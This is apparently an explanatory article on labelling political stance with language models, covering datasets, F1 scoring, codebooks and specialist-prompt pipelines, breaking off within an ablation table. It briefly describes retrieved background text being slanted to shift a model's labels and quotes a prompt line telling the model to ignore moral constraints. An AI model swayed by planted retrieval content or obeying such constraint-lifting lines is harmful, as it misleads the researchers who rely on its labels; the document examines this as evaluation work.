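# Labelling contested text with language models: specialist prompts, combining their judgments, and checking the labels against people

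## Stance labels, contested text and the shape of a staged pipeline

Stance detection is the task of working out from a text whether its author supports or opposes a target, which can be a person, policy, movement or event. The usual labels are Favor, Against and Neutral. People who study elections, public health or the spread of rumours use these labels to count the stances in thousands of posts. Since about 2023, many of them have given the labelling to large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that answer written instructions (prompts) with text. Some texts are easy to label, but careful readers with the same instructions label a good deal of political text differently, which makes it unclear what a correct machine label would be. Some researchers have responded by splitting the work among several prompts, a few of which tell the model to act as a specialist, and adding a final step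 that chooses the label.

### Stance, target and the three labels

The stance definitions in common use go back to a competition on English tweets, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016). A tweet counts as Favor if a reader can infer that the writer supports the target, whether the writer says so outright, attacks something opposed to the target, or passes on somebody else's approval. Against is defined the same way for opposition to the target, and all other tweets are labelled Neither.

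The Neither label covers both tweets whose writer is neutral towards the target and tweets that give no clue to the writer's stance. Annotators had a separate option for each, but they picked the neutral one for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the organisers merged the two. Later papers often print the merged class as Neutral, which is convenient but a little misleading. Most texts in the class give no clue to the writer's stance, so its size is not a count of moderates.

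The label also depends on how the researcher words the target. One tweet in the competition data says that pregnant women have rights and are more than walking incubators. It counts as Favor if the target is "legalization of abortion" and Against if the target is "pro-life movement". The target doesn't have to appear in the text. For example, praise for Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate counts as Against Donald Trump. About 30% of the tweets on Hillary Clinton contain neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and about 65% of the tweets on abortion lack the obvious keywords.

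This indirectness is what separates stance from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language. Take a city's congestion charge as the target, and two invented posts:

- "Best news all year, the council has scrapped the congestion charge!"
- "Gutted. They scrapped the congestion charge and the school road is choking again."

The cheerful post is Against and the miserable one is Favor, so a program that labelled happy posts Favor and unhappy ones Against would get both wrong.

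Stance also differs from attitude. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats an attitude as a private evaluation and a stance as a public statement of one. A label on a post records the public statement, so a post supporting a party line should be labelled Favor even if the person who wrote it privately doubts that line.

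### When careful readers disagree

A text is contested when careful readers who apply the same written rules (the codebook) give it different labels. At least eight crowd workers judged each of the 2016 tweets, and on average 73.1% of them chose the most popular label. That figure is not corrected for agreement by chance, as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, then kept only the tweets on which at least 60% of the workers agreed, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary", and set aside the other 28%. Researchers still use the remaining tweets as a benchmark for stance systems, so a high score there is weak evidence about how a system handles the texts that split people most.

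Annotators disagree because some are careless, because the rules are unclear, or because a text has several defensible readings. To address carelessness, the simplest of these, Mohammad and colleagues planted questions with known answers, about 5% of the data, and excluded any worker whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. This filter catches inattention but does nothing about the other two sources of disagreement.

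A Chinese example in *MSME* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows both of these. The target is an event, the cyberbullying of a violent offender's wife and daughter. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether Favor means siding with the family or approving of the bullying, but a sentence in the codebook settles this by defining Favor as the view that the wife and daughter deserve it. One comment grants that the daughter is innocent but asks whether the four girls who were beaten weren't innocent too. The reference label, the human label against which researchers score a model, is Favor because the question is considered sarcastic. A reader who knows the rule could still take the comment as a complaint about whose suffering gets attention, and not label it Favor. Clearer rules wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the writer meant.

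Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement over ambiguous texts is information. In their medical task, workers read a sentence and chose the relation it expresses between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. For each sentence, they added up the workers' choices into a vector and computed a clarity score, the cosine between that vector and the single most popular choice. When each worker picks one option, this is the largest count divided by the length of the vector. If eight annotators label stance this way, a unanimous text scores 1, a 5–3 split scores 5/√34, or 0.86, and a 3–3–2 split scores 3/√22, or 0.64. Aroyo and Welty also scored the relations, to find categories that nobody can apply clearly, and the workers. They removed the least clear sentences before judging a worker, so that workers weren't penalized for being given ambiguous text. They report that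 the worker scores were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. The same set of labels can therefore help to distinguish a poor annotator from a poor category and from an ambiguous text, provided researchers keep all the labels.

They also warned against the usual remedy of writing longer guidelines until people agree. The guidelines for one 2002 annotation project told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so annotators had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital in a sentence about her having left it. Such a rule raises agreement without improving quality. Expertise didn't remove the disagreement either, since the medical experts in their study agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences.

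*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave this idea the name still in use. Human label variation is plausible variation between annotators who are doing their best, and it excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Plank accepts a single correct label where people agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to forcing one onto questions like whether a comment is toxic, either by majority vote or by discarding the disputed items.

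Plank concedes that this position has a practical weakness, because telling errors apart from real variation is still an open problem. Doing so also takes many labels. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers to their medical sentences settled down only at about 15 workers per sentence, and the 2016 tweets had roughly eight. With eight workers, a 5–3 split may reflect two defensible readings or mistakes by three tired workers. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the field still mostly treats disagreement as noise.

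### From crowd workers to staged pipelines

Researchers first used language models for this work as cheaper annotators. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) evaluated GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and a later version of the paper found ChatGPT about as good as GPT-3 on a sentiment task and cheaper. The best-known comparison is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). ChatGPT labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, stance, topic and framing zero-shot, meaning from instructions alone, without labelled examples. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average and cost under $0.003 a label, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd price. Social scientists now use much newer models for larger jobs. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language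 Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to place parties on six issues from 235 manifestos in 21 languages. The models' averaged scores correlated highly with those of country specialists. The Manifesto Project's hand-coding took decades, and Benoit and colleagues call such datasets too expensive to replicate.

In the 2023 result, ChatGPT beat crowd workers, but that doesn't show that it can match a careful reader on a contested post. Its labels also agreed with one another more than trained annotators' labels did, but a model can consistently make the same mistake. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that models have been adopted as judges faster than they have been checked, and that the human judgments used to evaluate them are often questionable too. Munir and colleagues add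 that people increasingly check a model's labels instead of writing their own, and tend to accept any plausible suggestion. Human labels made that way are a poor independent test of the model.

A staged pipeline is meant to give better labels than a single prompt. The researcher first spells out what each label means for the target and sometimes gathers background facts. Several specialist prompts then tell the model to analyse the text as different kinds of expert. The analyses are combined either by a vote or by a final model call, the judge, that reads them all and picks the label. The rationale is that a single prompt asks the model to do too many things at once. For example, Zhang and colleagues discuss a tweet whose writer is sick of "someone" with three homes and a book deal ranting about the rich. The labeller has to know that this is Bernie Sanders, see the charge of hypocrisy, and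 connect it to the label Against. Lan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, built COLA, which runs three analyst prompts, then an advocate for each possible label, then a judge, so it makes seven calls per text when there are three labels. MSME looks up background and defines the labels for each target, then runs three expert prompts and a judge on each text.

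### Three datasets

The evidence for these pipelines comes largely from three collections.

| Dataset | Texts scored | Targets | Favor / Against / Neutral (%) | Score in the MSME tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 1,249 English tweets | 5 | 24.3 / 57.3 / 18.4 | F-avg |
| P-Stance | 2,156 English tweets | 3 | 47.8 / 52.2 / none | F-avg |
| Weibo-SD | 1,698 Chinese comments | 5 | 30.9 / 48.3 / 20.8 | macro-F1 |

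The SemEval-2016 targets are atheism, "climate change is a real concern", the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. The organisers found the tweets by hashtag, then deleted the hashtags so that a system could not infer the stance from a tag such as #HillNo. A separate task had 707 tweets for a sixth target, Donald Trump, and Lan and colleagues also use these tweets.

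P-Stance covers Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives its full size as 21,574 tweets from 2020, of which 2,156 are the test portion. P-Stance has no Neutral label, so a model has to decide only which stance a tweet takes, not whether it takes one. This makes the task a good deal easier.

Weibo-SD contains comments from the Chinese platform Weibo, and its targets are whole events involving several parties. Besides the cyberbullying case, they are a woman criticised for keeping a six-year-old boy out of a women's restroom, a police finding that Hu Xinyu died by suicide, a film company's lawsuit against influencers, and a woman who forgave the man who wronged her at a Water Splash Festival. It is unclear what Favor means for such targets, so Weibo-SD is the best of the three datasets for studying contested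 text. It is also small, and some of the people who made it also worked on MSME, so strong MSME results on it would be more convincing if an unrelated group repeated them.

### Precision, recall, F1 and its averages

Suppose a model labels 100 invented posts that already have reference labels.

| Reference label | Model: Favor | Model: Against | Model: Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
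| Against | 4 | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| Neutral | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 50 | 16 | 100 |

Precision for Favor is the share of the model's Favor labels that are correct, 24 of 34, or 0.71. Recall is the share of the true Favor posts that the model found, 24 of 30, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. F1 is 0.75 for Favor, 0.80 for Against and 0.39 for Neutral.

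F-avg, the mean of the Favor and Against F1 scores, is 0.78. Macro-F1, the mean over all three labels, is 13 points lower at 0.65 because the model is bad at Neutral. Neutral posts still affect F-avg, because the 13 that the model labelled Favor or Against lower the precision of those labels. If the model had labelled all 20 Neutral posts correctly, F-avg would be 0.84. The table of datasets shows that MSME's scores on Weibo-SD and SemEval-2016 use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. On P-Stance the two measures are the same because there are only two labels.

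Scores depend just as much on how the targets are combined. The 2016 competition pooled the tweets on all targets and computed F-avg once, while Zhang and colleagues, for MSME, compute it for each target and average the results. Labelling every tweet with its target's most common stance scores 65.2 out of 100 when pooled and 40.1 when averaged by target. The competition winner scored 67.8 pooled and 56.0 averaged, so a modern per-target average is not comparable with the well-known 67.8. Per-target averages are also sensitive to small samples. The climate target has only 11 Against tweets in the test set, so a single tweet changes recall for that label by nine points.

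These scores also measure the gap between sentiment and stance. Mohammad and colleagues tested a hypothetical system that had the human sentiment label for every test tweet and the best possible rule for converting sentiment to stance on each target. Pooled across targets, it scored 57.2, below the 65.2 from always guessing the most common stance. Averaged by target, it scored 53.1, which was better than guessing but below the 58.0 of a simple classifier trained on word and character sequences.

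All of these measures give a text that all eight annotators labelled Favor the same weight as one that split them five to three. Plank describes an alternative, soft evaluation, which compares the model's probabilities with the distribution of human labels, for instance by cross-entropy. Soft evaluation needs datasets that keep every annotator's label. Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from label variation still scored their models against a single label per text.

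## Preparing the question: label definitions, background facts and written rules

MSME prepares its background facts and label definitions once for each target, before it labels any text. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 13 targets, so it prepared 13 sets of notes for about 5,100 posts. A bad definition therefore affects every post on that target, while a wrong answer to a later prompt usually affects only one.

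### How MSME prepares a target

To gather facts, the program sends the target to a web search service, extracts the main text of the results and cuts it into chunks. It compares the chunks by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. When two chunks are nearly the same, it drops one. It joins the three most relevant remaining chunks into one block of background, which it uses for every post on the target. One of the specialist prompts later filters this block for each post.

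A model given no background labelled the tweet about three homes and a book deal None, because the tweet doesn't name Bernie Sanders. Zhang and colleagues provide the background that Sanders is a democratic socialist who wants higher taxes on the wealthy, which connects him to "ranting about the rich". But this background doesn't mention the homes or the book deal, so the model still has to supply those facts. A search on the target's name finds general facts about a politician and will often miss the detail that a post alludes to.

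MSME shows the model four worked examples and asks it to define the labels for the new target in the same form. In one example, the target is a college professor's dismissal over controversial remarks. Favor means "The professor deserved to be dismissed" and Against means "The professor should not have been dismissed". This step produced the definition of Favor for the cyberbullying target, that the wife and daughter deserve it.

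Without that definition, a model labelled the comment about the four beaten girls Against, partly because the commenter condemns the father's violence. That reason is irrelevant because the target is the bullying of the family. Defining the label with a full claim excludes it, although the model still has to recognise the sarcasm. Other Weibo targets also need their labels defined this way. Favor towards a police finding presumably means believing it, while Favor towards a lawsuit means siding with whoever brought it. Neutral has no definition and covers all remaining comments.

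### What the preparation adds

MSME's first stage builds on BKEL ("background knowledge and explicit labels"), a simpler method from *Research on Stance Detection with Generative Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the Weibo dataset. BKEL puts a short background note and the label definitions into one prompt and asks for the label. The MSME tests compared it with a bare prompt containing only the target and the text. The standard model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

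| Method | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | Weibo-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 59.5 | 72.4 | 48.3 |
| Bare prompt plus step-by-step reasoning | 63.0 | 75.3 | 51.4 |
| BKEL | 68.3 | 79.4 | 60.6 |
| MSME's first stage, then a single prompt | 68.0 | 79.2 | 59.9 |
| All of MSME | 74.7 | 85.1 | 68.5 |

BKEL scores 7 to 12 points higher than the bare prompt, which is more than half of full MSME's gain on each dataset. The facts MSME finds by search and the definitions its model writes work about as well as BKEL's notes, so automating the preparation barely lowered scores on these targets.

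The gains from BKEL vary a lot by target. It adds 18 points on the cyberbullying case and 15 on "climate change is a real concern", where it is unclear what the labels mean, but less than one point on the feminist movement and on Joe Biden. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the definitions, but BKEL also adds 13 points on Donald Trump, which is a clear target. BKEL changes the facts and the definitions together, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much each contributes.

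### The codebook as the general form

A codebook does the same job at greater length. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, divide an entry into the label the model must return, a definition, and optional examples of texts that do and don't fit, with explanations. The prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) have a definition, rules for Yes, rules for No, a description of borderline cases and five keywords or synonyms. In that study, a model helps draft each entry from the article that used the concept, and the researchers check every part against the article. MSME has no such check. Halterman and Keith say the preparation stage "cannot be bypassed or automated".

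The same word can stand for different concepts. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares four codebooks that define "protest" differently. A researcher who just asks the model "Is this a protest?" gets whatever mixture of these definitions the model has absorbed, and may not notice that the answer depends on a choice of definition.

Good entries also specify what to exclude. One codebook, for speeches in the European Parliament, has a question on whether a sentence discusses environmental harm, with a rule that the effects of climate policy don't count. A sentence about the Paris Agreement limiting warming is therefore a No, though many annotators would probably label it Yes without that rule.

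Mixed cases need their own rules. A codebook for debates in the Council of the EU rates approval of a proposal from 1 to 5. If a speaker gives both a preferred position and an acceptable compromise, annotators must code the preferred position. If the level of approval is hard to judge, they must choose 3. Choosing 3 in unclear cases is practical, but it puts balanced speakers and unclear speakers in the same category, much as the merged Neither label does in the 2016 tweets. For a dataset of economic news, researchers averaged at least seven ratings per excerpt and discarded the excerpts that came out exactly in the middle, so scores on this dataset have the same weakness as scores on the 2016 tweets.

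Researchers usually have to revise a codebook several times. For *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026) began with targets from earlier studies and let three trained assistants add new ones as they read Reddit posts. Unclear cases were settled in weekly discussions. The final list had 138 targets, and agreement between the assistants rose as the list stabilized.

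Togay and colleagues then put the codebook's short target descriptions into the prompts of 11 models and tested them on 200 posts. The models had to name both the target and the stance. The descriptions raised the F1 for naming the target in ten models and left it unchanged in the other. The F1 for stance rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in four. Many of these changes are only a point or two, which could be due to chance with 200 posts, but they suggest that describing a target helps a model recognise it more than it helps the model judge a post's stance.

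### Model, size, examples and prompt style

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, froze their codebooks and varied everything else. They ran six models that anyone can download, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four tasks that people had already labelled:

- approval of a proposal in 1,110 contributions to EU Council debates
- mentions of environmental harm in 1,037 sentences from the European Parliament, with follow-up questions about who is affected
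- positive or negative news about the US economy in 420 newspaper excerpts
- the policy area of 4,165 speeches in New Zealand's parliament, from eight options

McLaren and colleagues first gave each model only the instructions, then added the codebook's examples. They kept the examples when they tried a persona prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert political scientist and annotator, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

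A different model came first on each task, and average macro-F1 ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. Examples raised the average for DeepSeek R1 by about 0.05 and lowered it for GPT-OSS and Qwen 3, the two strongest models. The persona cut Llama 3.1's average from about 0.40 to below 0.30. Bigger versions of a model weren't reliably better. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored higher with 8 billion parameters than with 14 or 32 billion. McLaren and colleagues conclude that no model, size or prompt style is best in general, and that researchers have to test the options on their own task.

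The advice is sound, but the scoring probably exaggerates some of these swings. On the economic news, Qwen 2.5 matched the human label 73% of the time, but its macro-F1 was 0.37. With two labels and 39% of the excerpts positive, 73% accuracy can't produce a macro-F1 below about 0.65. Probably the model sometimes gave answers other than the two allowed, and the average counted each kind of stray answer as another label with an F1 of zero. Cohen's kappa, which McLaren and colleagues also report, counts a stray answer as one more disagreement, so it drops much less. The table shows both measures, averaged over the four tasks.

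| Model | F1, instructions only | Kappa, instructions only | Kappa, plus examples | Kappa, examples and persona | Kappa, examples and step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
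| Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The models are much closer together on kappa, and DeepSeek R1 moves from fourth to first. The persona changes kappa by less than 0.02 for every model. Examples help only Qwen 2.5, and only slightly. The odd pattern for size also disappears. DeepSeek R1's kappa rises at every step from 0.09 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.43 at 70 billion, while Gemma 3 stops improving at 12 billion and Qwen 3 gains little after 4 billion. A researcher should therefore force the model to return only permitted labels before comparing prompts, because a formatting problem can otherwise look like bad judgment.

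McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once and give no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. They didn't test closed models, and because they never varied the definitions, their results don't show how much a good definition helps.

They also recommend first running a few affordable models with plain instructions on a few hundred human-labelled texts, then picking the best one, and trying examples or prompt styles only if the result isn't good enough. Rewriting a prompt after seeing its score fits it to those texts, so the final score has to come from texts not used in the revisions. Alternatively, a researcher can give the model the human annotators' codebook unchanged, which also makes the comparison between the model and the annotators fair.

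### Whether models follow the written rules

A definition only helps if the model uses it. High accuracy doesn't prove that it does, because the model may already associate the label's name with roughly the right texts. To test whether models follow definitions or rely on label names, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, 2026) shuffled the definitions in three political codebooks so that each one belonged to the wrong label. A model that follows the codebook should then choose the label whose new definition fits the text.

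When the definitions were shuffled among the labels, Mistral-7B, a small model, mostly didn't follow them. On US protest reports, it followed the shuffled definitions for 11% of texts and the labels' original meanings for 56%. On party manifesto sentences, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of its other answers matched neither. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest reports and none of the manifesto sentences. Training two small models on human-labelled texts made both follow the original meanings more closely.

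Examples had much more influence. In one test, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels and added labelled examples similar to the text being classified. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was 0.37 when the examples kept their old labels and 0.74 when their labels matched the new definitions. A researcher who revises a codebook but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore get labels that follow the old rules. Examples also have to be relevant. Randomly chosen ones lowered the scores in all 12 comparisons, and the BKEL paper likewise found that examples about the same target helped while examples about other targets made results worse.

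Shuffled definitions are an extreme test, since real codebooks rarely contradict the ordinary meaning of their labels, and the models tested were far weaker than the best current ones. The result is still relevant to contested targets, where the ordinary meaning of "Favor" is the problem. MSME may avoid some of this problem because its expert prompts ask for the full claim as the answer instead of the word "Favor", but nobody has tested whether that makes a difference.

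### When the background takes a side

In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) tested the effect of adding background facts without definitions. They gave eight models each tweet with either a Wikipedia excerpt or a summary from a web search, using three datasets with 12 targets. The Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the web text lowered it in 22. On tweets about COVID-19, for example, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 9 points with the Wikipedia text and 11 with the web text.

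They trace much of this to the stance of the background text. For each target, they asked the model what stance it saw in the background, then measured how much more often it gave that label to tweets when the background was in the prompt. If a model reads the background as Against, and labels 40% of tweets Against without it and 52% with it, the net adoption rate is 12 points. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the labels that changed to match the background's stance were more often wrong than right.

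Nguyen and Kim also had a model subtly rewrite the Wikipedia text to favour or oppose the target without changing its facts. With the opposing version, Claude 3 Haiku's macro-F1 on the 2016 tweets fell by 20.5 points, compared with a fall of 5.1 points with the original text. Telling models not to adopt the background's stance didn't reliably help, and fine-tuning reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Someone could therefore shift the labels for a whole target by editing the pages that a pipeline retrieves.

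This is hard to reconcile with the idea that background facts explain BKEL's gains. The studies used different models and background texts, but the simplest explanation for both results is that BKEL's definitions help more than its facts hurt. MSME's filter may also protect it, but Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on irrelevant passages, not slanted ones.

Background facts should matter most for events that happened after a model's training data ends, because the model wasn't trained on them. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one reason why MSME gains most on the Weibo events. That is plausible, but those events also have the least clear labels. Search also works worst for such events, because early coverage often relies on one side's account. Removing near-duplicates removes repeated wording but not repeated viewpoints, so all three chunks could come from the same side. For old posts,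 a search today returns pages written after the post, with facts its author couldn't have known. Limiting the search to pages published before the post would help.

### When the definition decides the dispute

A clear definition can also settle a disagreement that the researcher meant to measure. In MSME, Favor toward atheism means supporting it "as a valid worldview", and Against means opposing atheism and advocating theism. Under these definitions, a Christian's post calling atheism a respectable position is Favor, while an agnostic's post calling atheists arrogant arguably isn't Against, because it doesn't advocate theism. The people who labelled the 2016 tweets used a broader rule that counted any sign of support or opposition, so the model is scored against labels made under a different rule.

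The wording of the cyberbullying definition also affects the labels. Some commenters may think that nobody deserves abuse but that the family owes the victims an apology. The word "deserve" tends to move such commenters towards Against or Neutral, while "the public anger at the family is justified" would make some of them Favor. Both wordings are defensible, and the choice between them could change how divided the public appears to be.

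No wording avoids this, so a person should choose the wording and publish it. With 13 targets, a researcher can read the model's definitions in a few minutes. The researcher can also write a second defensible definition for each contested target, label a few hundred posts under both definitions, and report how many labels change.

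## Specialist roles: what each expert prompt does and what it adds

MSME prepares the same background and label definitions for every post on a target. It then runs the specialist prompts on one post at a time. A pipeline can catch an allusion or a joke at this step, which also accounts for most of its cost. Each role combines a persona, such as "you are a linguist", with a sub-task, such as explaining the rhetorical devices in a tweet. The tests of COLA and MSME remove the persona and the sub-task together, so they measure what a role adds but not how much each part contributes.

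### What each prompt asks for

| Role | Reads | Sub-task | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLA: linguist | tweet | explain grammar, tense, rhetorical devices and word choice, and how they affect meaning | analysis |
| COLA: domain specialist | tweet, target | explain the people, events, parties and religions in the tweet and how they relate to the target | analysis |
| COLA: heavy social media user | tweet | analyse content, emotional tone and implied meaning | analysis |
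| MSME: Knowledge Expert | post, target, label definitions, all the background | keep the background that bears on the stance and draw a conclusion from each piece | kept facts, conclusions, label |
| MSME: Label Expert | post, target, label definitions, kept facts | split Favor and Against into narrower claims and choose one | narrower claims, analysis, chosen claim |
| MSME: Pragmatic Expert | post, target, label definitions, kept facts | find devices such as irony and work out what the writer means | devices, analysis, label |

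Lan and colleagues designed COLA's analysts on the assumption that a model knows more than it uses when asked only for a label. One of their examples is a tweet that ends "No more Republicans! #ByeByeGOP", with Donald Trump as the target. To label it Against, the model has to know that the hashtag rejects the Republican Party and that Trump is a Republican. The analyst in the role of a social media user should supply the meaning of the hashtag, and the domain specialist should supply the link to Trump. The three analyses then go to advocates, one for each possible label.

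All three COLA prompts end with "Do nothing else", and none of them asks for a stance. The domain specialist's prompt has a blank for the specialist's profession and is the only one that names the target. The linguist and the social media user can therefore report that a tweet sounds angry, but a later prompt has to connect that anger to the target.

MSME gives its three experts the target and its label definitions, and each expert returns its own label. The Knowledge Expert has to run first because the facts it keeps go into the other two experts' prompts. The prompts for the Knowledge Expert and the Label Expert tell the model to "speak freely without considering moral constraints", presumably to stop it from refusing to discuss offensive posts.

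### A tweet about volcanoes

Zhang and colleagues print the full output for one tweet, "ONE Volcano emits more pollution than man has in our HISTORY!" The target is "climate change is a real concern".

The Knowledge Expert kept three items: the World Health Organization's view that climate change is among the gravest dangers to human health, the point that poorer communities emit little but suffer most, and the comment's suggestion that a volcano can emit more than all human activity. It drew a conclusion from each, for example that the comment plays down the need for human action, and all three conclusions support the label Against.

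The third item restates the tweet instead of giving background, although the prompt tells the model to select complete sentences from the retrieved text. The model also took information from the tweet in another example, where the tweet quotes a Bible verse and the target is atheism. It kept two statements from a ten-sentence passage about atheism and added that the quotation comes from Matthew, which is in the tweet but not in the passage. That addition is true and useful, but the kept items go to the other experts as background, so they would receive any misreading of the post at this step as fact.

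The Label Expert wrote three narrower claims for Favor and three for Against. It chose "Argues that human activity has a negligible impact compared to natural phenomena", which is nearly a paraphrase of the tweet because the prompt deliberately asks the model to divide the labels according to the content of the post. Each post therefore gets its own list, and a researcher would first need to fix one list for the whole target to count how many people hold each narrower claim.

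The Pragmatic Expert reported hyperbole and irony, and interpreted the writer as saying that human contributions to climate change are negligible. Hyperbole is right, but irony is doubtful because the writer seems to mean the claim. For the Bible verse, it reported allusion and irony, whereas a simpler prompt that only asked which devices the tweet contains found just allusion. Asking a model to look for irony may well make it report irony that isn't there.

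All three experts and the final judge pointed to Against for the volcano tweet, but a single prompt could probably have got this one right too. The Knowledge Expert's contribution is clearer for a quotation from Christopher Hitchens, "Morality is not derived from religion, it precedes it", where the target is again atheism. The quotation doesn't mention atheism, but a retrieved sentence about atheist organisations defending secular ethics links it to Favor.

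The narrower claims can also stretch a label. For the cyberbullying target, Favor means that the wife and daughter deserve the abuse, and Zhang and colleagues say this can cover "sympathy for victims" of the husband's violence. Many people could feel that sympathy and still oppose harassing the family. For the Bible verse, the Label Expert wrote that the comment neither supports atheism nor criticises it directly, then chose a claim about the importance of faith, which it had put under Against. The original definition of Against, "Oppose atheism and advocate for theism", was narrower. Nobody will check a new set of narrower claims for each of 5,100 posts, though a person could check the 13 sets of definitions.

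### Roles chosen from labelled examples

COLA and MSME use the same roles for every post. *DEEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) chooses roles for each post, using tweets that people have already labelled.

Wang and colleagues first show the model two worked examples with hand-written experts, such as a social media expert and a political expert. The model then names three experts for every training tweet, writes a discussion between them and gives a label. This produced more than 1,400 experts, including a chess expert and an ethanol expert, and 73% of them each made up less than 0.05% of all appearances. Wang and colleagues drop experts whose discussions led to the correct label less than half the time, then keep the 10 to 30 remaining experts that appear most often. For a new tweet, the program finds similar training tweets and retrieves three of their experts. The model then writes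 the whole discussion and the label in one response.

The accuracy filter is crude because each discussion ends in one label, which counts for or against all three experts in it. An expert who mostly appears on easy tweets will therefore look accurate.

Retrieval mainly prevents badly chosen roles. In one example, a Twitter user tells Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, to find a new job, bets that it won't be as a doctor, and ends the tweet with #Trump. When the model invented its own experts, it picked a medical expert, who read the tweet as an insult to doctors and possibly a criticism of Trump. DEEM retrieved a political expert, who read it as support for Trump.

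Wang and colleagues tested DEEM on eight targets or pairs of targets, all American politicians. With a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average F-avg was 76.3 for a bare prompt, 78.3 with two labelled examples, 81.9 when the model invented its own experts and 83.4 for DEEM. Retrieving two to five experts worked best, and scores fell sharply with ten or more. Wang and colleagues seem to have explored these settings on the same tweets they report scores for, which would inflate DEEM's scores slightly. DEEM also needs thousands of labelled tweets on the same politicians, so it can't be used for a new event with no labelled data.

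### What removing a role costs

Lan and colleagues ran COLA on GPT-3.5, removed its analysts one at a time and then all together, and scored each version on the six SemEval-2016 targets.

| COLA version | Trump | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion | Atheism | Climate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All analysts | 68.5 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| No linguist | 64.3 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 68.7 |
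| No domain specialist | 66.5 | 79.2 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 70.7 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| No social media user | 64.8 | 76.8 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 63.5 | 66.9 |
| No analysts | 64.4 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 62.3 | 66.7 |

The three analysts together add 3.8 points on average. Removing only the social media user lowers performance by 3.6 points, so the linguist and the domain specialist add almost nothing without it. The three analyses probably overlap a lot, since they are all based on the same short tweet.

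On the feminist movement, COLA improved when Lan and colleagues removed either the domain specialist or the social media user, and it did best with no analysts. One possible reason is that the social media user describes a tweet's emotional tone without knowing the target. Tweets in favour of feminism are often angry or weary, like the one in the paper complaining that people can't understand feminism even after a calm explanation. An analysis that stresses the negative tone could push the later prompts towards Against. But the differences are only one or two points on 285 tweets, so chance could also explain them. The paper's own scores for full COLA also differ by two points on climate, with 67.5 in this test and 65.5 in the main results. COLA without the linguist also scores 65.5 in this test.

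MSME's experts add more. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three models. Each table cell shows the change in points on SemEval-2016, P-Stance and Weibo-SD, in that order.

| Removed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Expert | −2.9 / −3.8 / −3.4 | −2.3 / −3.2 / −1.9 | −2.4 / −2.2 / −2.1 |
| Label Expert | −1.6 / −1.6 / −4.5 | −2.1 / −1.8 / −2.4 | −1.3 / −1.3 / −2.8 |
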